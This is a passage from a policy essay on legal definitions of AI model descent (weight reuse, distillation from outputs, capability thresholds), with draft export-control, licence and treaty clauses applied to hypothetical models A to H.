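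The presumption should be weaker for training on outputs than for reuse of weights. H's developer can prove that H started from random weights, but to prove that none of its training data came from P, it would have to account for trillions of words. A drafter could shift the burden of proof on outputs to the developer only if there is specific evidence, such as API logs linking the developer to the accounts that collected P's answers. The developer could then rebut the presumption with its dataset list, without having to explain every stray web page.

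A developer should also be able to demand that a neutral laboratory run the decisive test. Danziger and Astée each gave the court their own marker study, and the two studies' figures differed by more than 0.1.

### A separate offence for extraction

The conduct offence reduces a different kind of miss, because it applies to D's developer even if nobody can establish D's origin from the model or if D performs poorly. Given the dispute over H.R. 8283, a sensible version would require intent and a minimum scale. It would cover anyone who knowingly breaks a specific ban by collecting, say, 100,000 or more of P's answers to train a model, and anyone who knowingly trains on answers that someone else collected that way.

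However, enforcement depends on the accuser's logs, which a neutral examiner would have to see. Making this conduct an offence also does not take D out of circulation, so the rule still needs its other parts.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a condition that exempts someone from liability they would otherwise face. Maldonado wants H.R. 8283 to include explicit safe harbours for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. She warns that political pressure can stretch a law beyond its original target, which here is closed models. Plant law has long had similar exemptions. Breeders' rights don't extend to private non-commercial use, experiments or the breeding of other varieties.

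For models, a research safe harbour could let anyone who has permission to hold P, or who uses it through its API, distil or fine-tune it if they keep the resulting weights inside a registered institution and don't sell access. The rule would then restrict fewer harmless projects. Without the safe harbour, developers of lineage tests could not lawfully make the derivatives they need to try the tests on. However, a copy of D that leaks from a registered institution is as dangerous as any other, so for the most capable models the institution would also need to meet security standards.

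The other safe harbour protects users who do not know a model's history, such as a hospital that downloads D. The hospital would face no penalty for anything it did before the neutral body published a notice about D, and would then have perhaps 90 days to stop using D or apply for permission. This limits the harm to such users whether or not the listing is correct. However, it also keeps D in use for longer, and a developer might try to exploit the protection through a friendly intermediary. The safe harbour should therefore exclude anyone who commissioned the model, shares an owner with its developer, or deliberately avoided finding out where it came from.

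### A to H under every criterion

The next table applies each criterion in its most workable wording. "Outputs" means training on answers collected from P for that purpose, with a limit of one generation. "Data" means P's own collection, excluding public web pages that any developer might gather. "Capability" means a score no more than 5 points below P's, and "conduct" means the extraction offence just described. The letter shows how somebody could establish the answer: W from the weights, Q by queries, and R only from records.

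| Model | Weights | Outputs | Architecture | Data | Capability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, W or Q | No, W | Yes, W | Yes, W | Yes, Q | No, R |
| B | Yes, W or Q | Depends, R | Yes, W | Yes, W | Probably, Q | No, R |
| C | Yes, W or Q | Depends, R | Yes, W | Yes, W | Yes, Q | No, R |
| D | No, W | Yes, R | No, W | No, R | Depends, Q | Yes, R |
| E | No, W | No, R | Depends, W | No, R | Depends, Q | No, R |
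| F | No, W | No, R | Yes, W | No, R | Depends, Q | No, R |
| G | No, W | No, R | Depends, W | Yes, R | Depends, Q | No, R |
| H | No, W | No, R | Depends, W | No, R | Yes, Q | No, R |

The outputs criterion covers B and C only if their developers used P's answers for the extra training. The architecture criterion covers E, G and H only if their developers happened to choose P's design. Whether the capability criterion covers D to G depends on how well the training went.

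Several letters depend on conditions from the earlier sections. P's Q under weights is proof only if P's developer kept the training order. G's R under data would become W or Q if the custodian had marked the data in advance. Confidence in a low capability score usually requires the weights.

The only criteria D definitely meets are outputs and conduct, and neither can be proved without records. A drafter who wants to cover D can either compel people to produce records or rely on D's capability, regardless of its teacher. Which of these is possible depends on the legal instrument.

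### A clause for an export control

> A person needs a licence to export or publish the weights of P. The same applies to the weights of any model that reaches the pass mark in Annex 1 if (a) anyone made the model by altering, combining or further training P's weights, directly or through other models, or (b) the person knows, or has notice from the Department, that the model's developer trained it on 100,000 or more answers collected from P, directly or through another of the developer's own models.

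The clause covers D if D reaches the pass mark. D's developer needs a licence because it knows what it did, while a university that downloaded D needs one only after the Department has given notice. The clause includes the words "or publish" because otherwise D's developer could put the weights on a public site, leaving nothing to license.

E is outside the clause if its developer is independent of D's, but inside if the same company made both. H is outside because it took nothing from P. A government worried about H can list it by its own capabilities, but that would require a separate entry covering every model above a published capability threshold.

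An export control can use these intermediate grounds because the government can compel records from exporters within its jurisdiction, and an exporter can appeal against a notice. If D's developer is abroad and outside the government's jurisdiction, the clause has little effect on the developer, and the government can only impose sanctions for the conduct.

### A clause for a licence

> You may distribute a Derivative only to people who accept these terms. A Derivative is any model that you make by altering, combining or further training the Model's weights, or by training on at least 100,000 outputs of the Model or of a Derivative. If we have specific grounds to ask, you will show an independent auditor how you made a model. If you refuse, that model counts as a Derivative.

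D's developer accepted terms when it signed up for P's API, so this clause would cover D whatever its score. If D's developer published D without the terms, P's developer could sue D's developer, but not the hospital that downloaded D. E is a Derivative if its developer accepted the terms along with D. Otherwise the clause doesn't bind E's developer. The clause can't cover H.

This definition of descent is the broadest of the three because it includes outputs through any number of generations and sets no minimum threshold. That breadth is tolerable because the definition binds only people who accepted it, and the duties are light. The parties can also agree on the presumption in advance, so a court doesn't have to decide whether imposing one is fair.

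### A clause for a treaty

> No Party shall allow anyone to publish or transfer a model if the Joint Inspectorate finds that the model reaches the agreed score or was made from P's weights. Each Party shall admit inspectors within 30 days of a request, and refusing to admit them is a breach.

This clause covers any of D, E and H that reaches the agreed score. The inspectorate doesn't have to establish which model taught D or whether E's developer had heard of P. If D falls short of the score, the treaty doesn't restrict it, although D's developer may still have committed an offence under national law.

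Treaty parties need narrower grounds of proof than a company or a government acting at home, because a state that accuses another has to show its evidence to a government with strong reason to reject it. Distillation is a poor basis for an accusation because the best evidence of it is a private company's API logs. Inspectors from both sides can watch a model being tested and can rerun a comparison of weights. The state that owns P would have to bring some of P's weights for the comparison, but the quick version of the independence test works on one layer at a time, so the state might need to bring only a single layer, which nobody could run as a model.

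The sentence about refusal serves the same purpose. A state might never be able to prove that a closed model behind a foreign API came from P, but it can easily prove that it asked for an inspection and that 30 days passed. Governments would find a presumption based on a query score much harder to accept, because one false positive would require a state to prove its innocence.

The clause has one inspectorate make the finding because national courts applying similar words can reach different results. The mandarin variety Tang Gold is not essentially derived from Nadorcott under English law, but might be under EU law, because the two texts differ by a few words. A supermarket can therefore sell the fruit in one country and perhaps not in another. If a model's weights are public, the most permissive reading would in effect apply everywhere.

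The drawback of this simple rule is that governments would have to restrict H, which makes sense only if they regard P's abilities as dangerous in anyone's hands. If they instead want to stop rivals from profiting from their companies' work, they would again need to determine whether one model descends from another, which they can rarely prove to each other.
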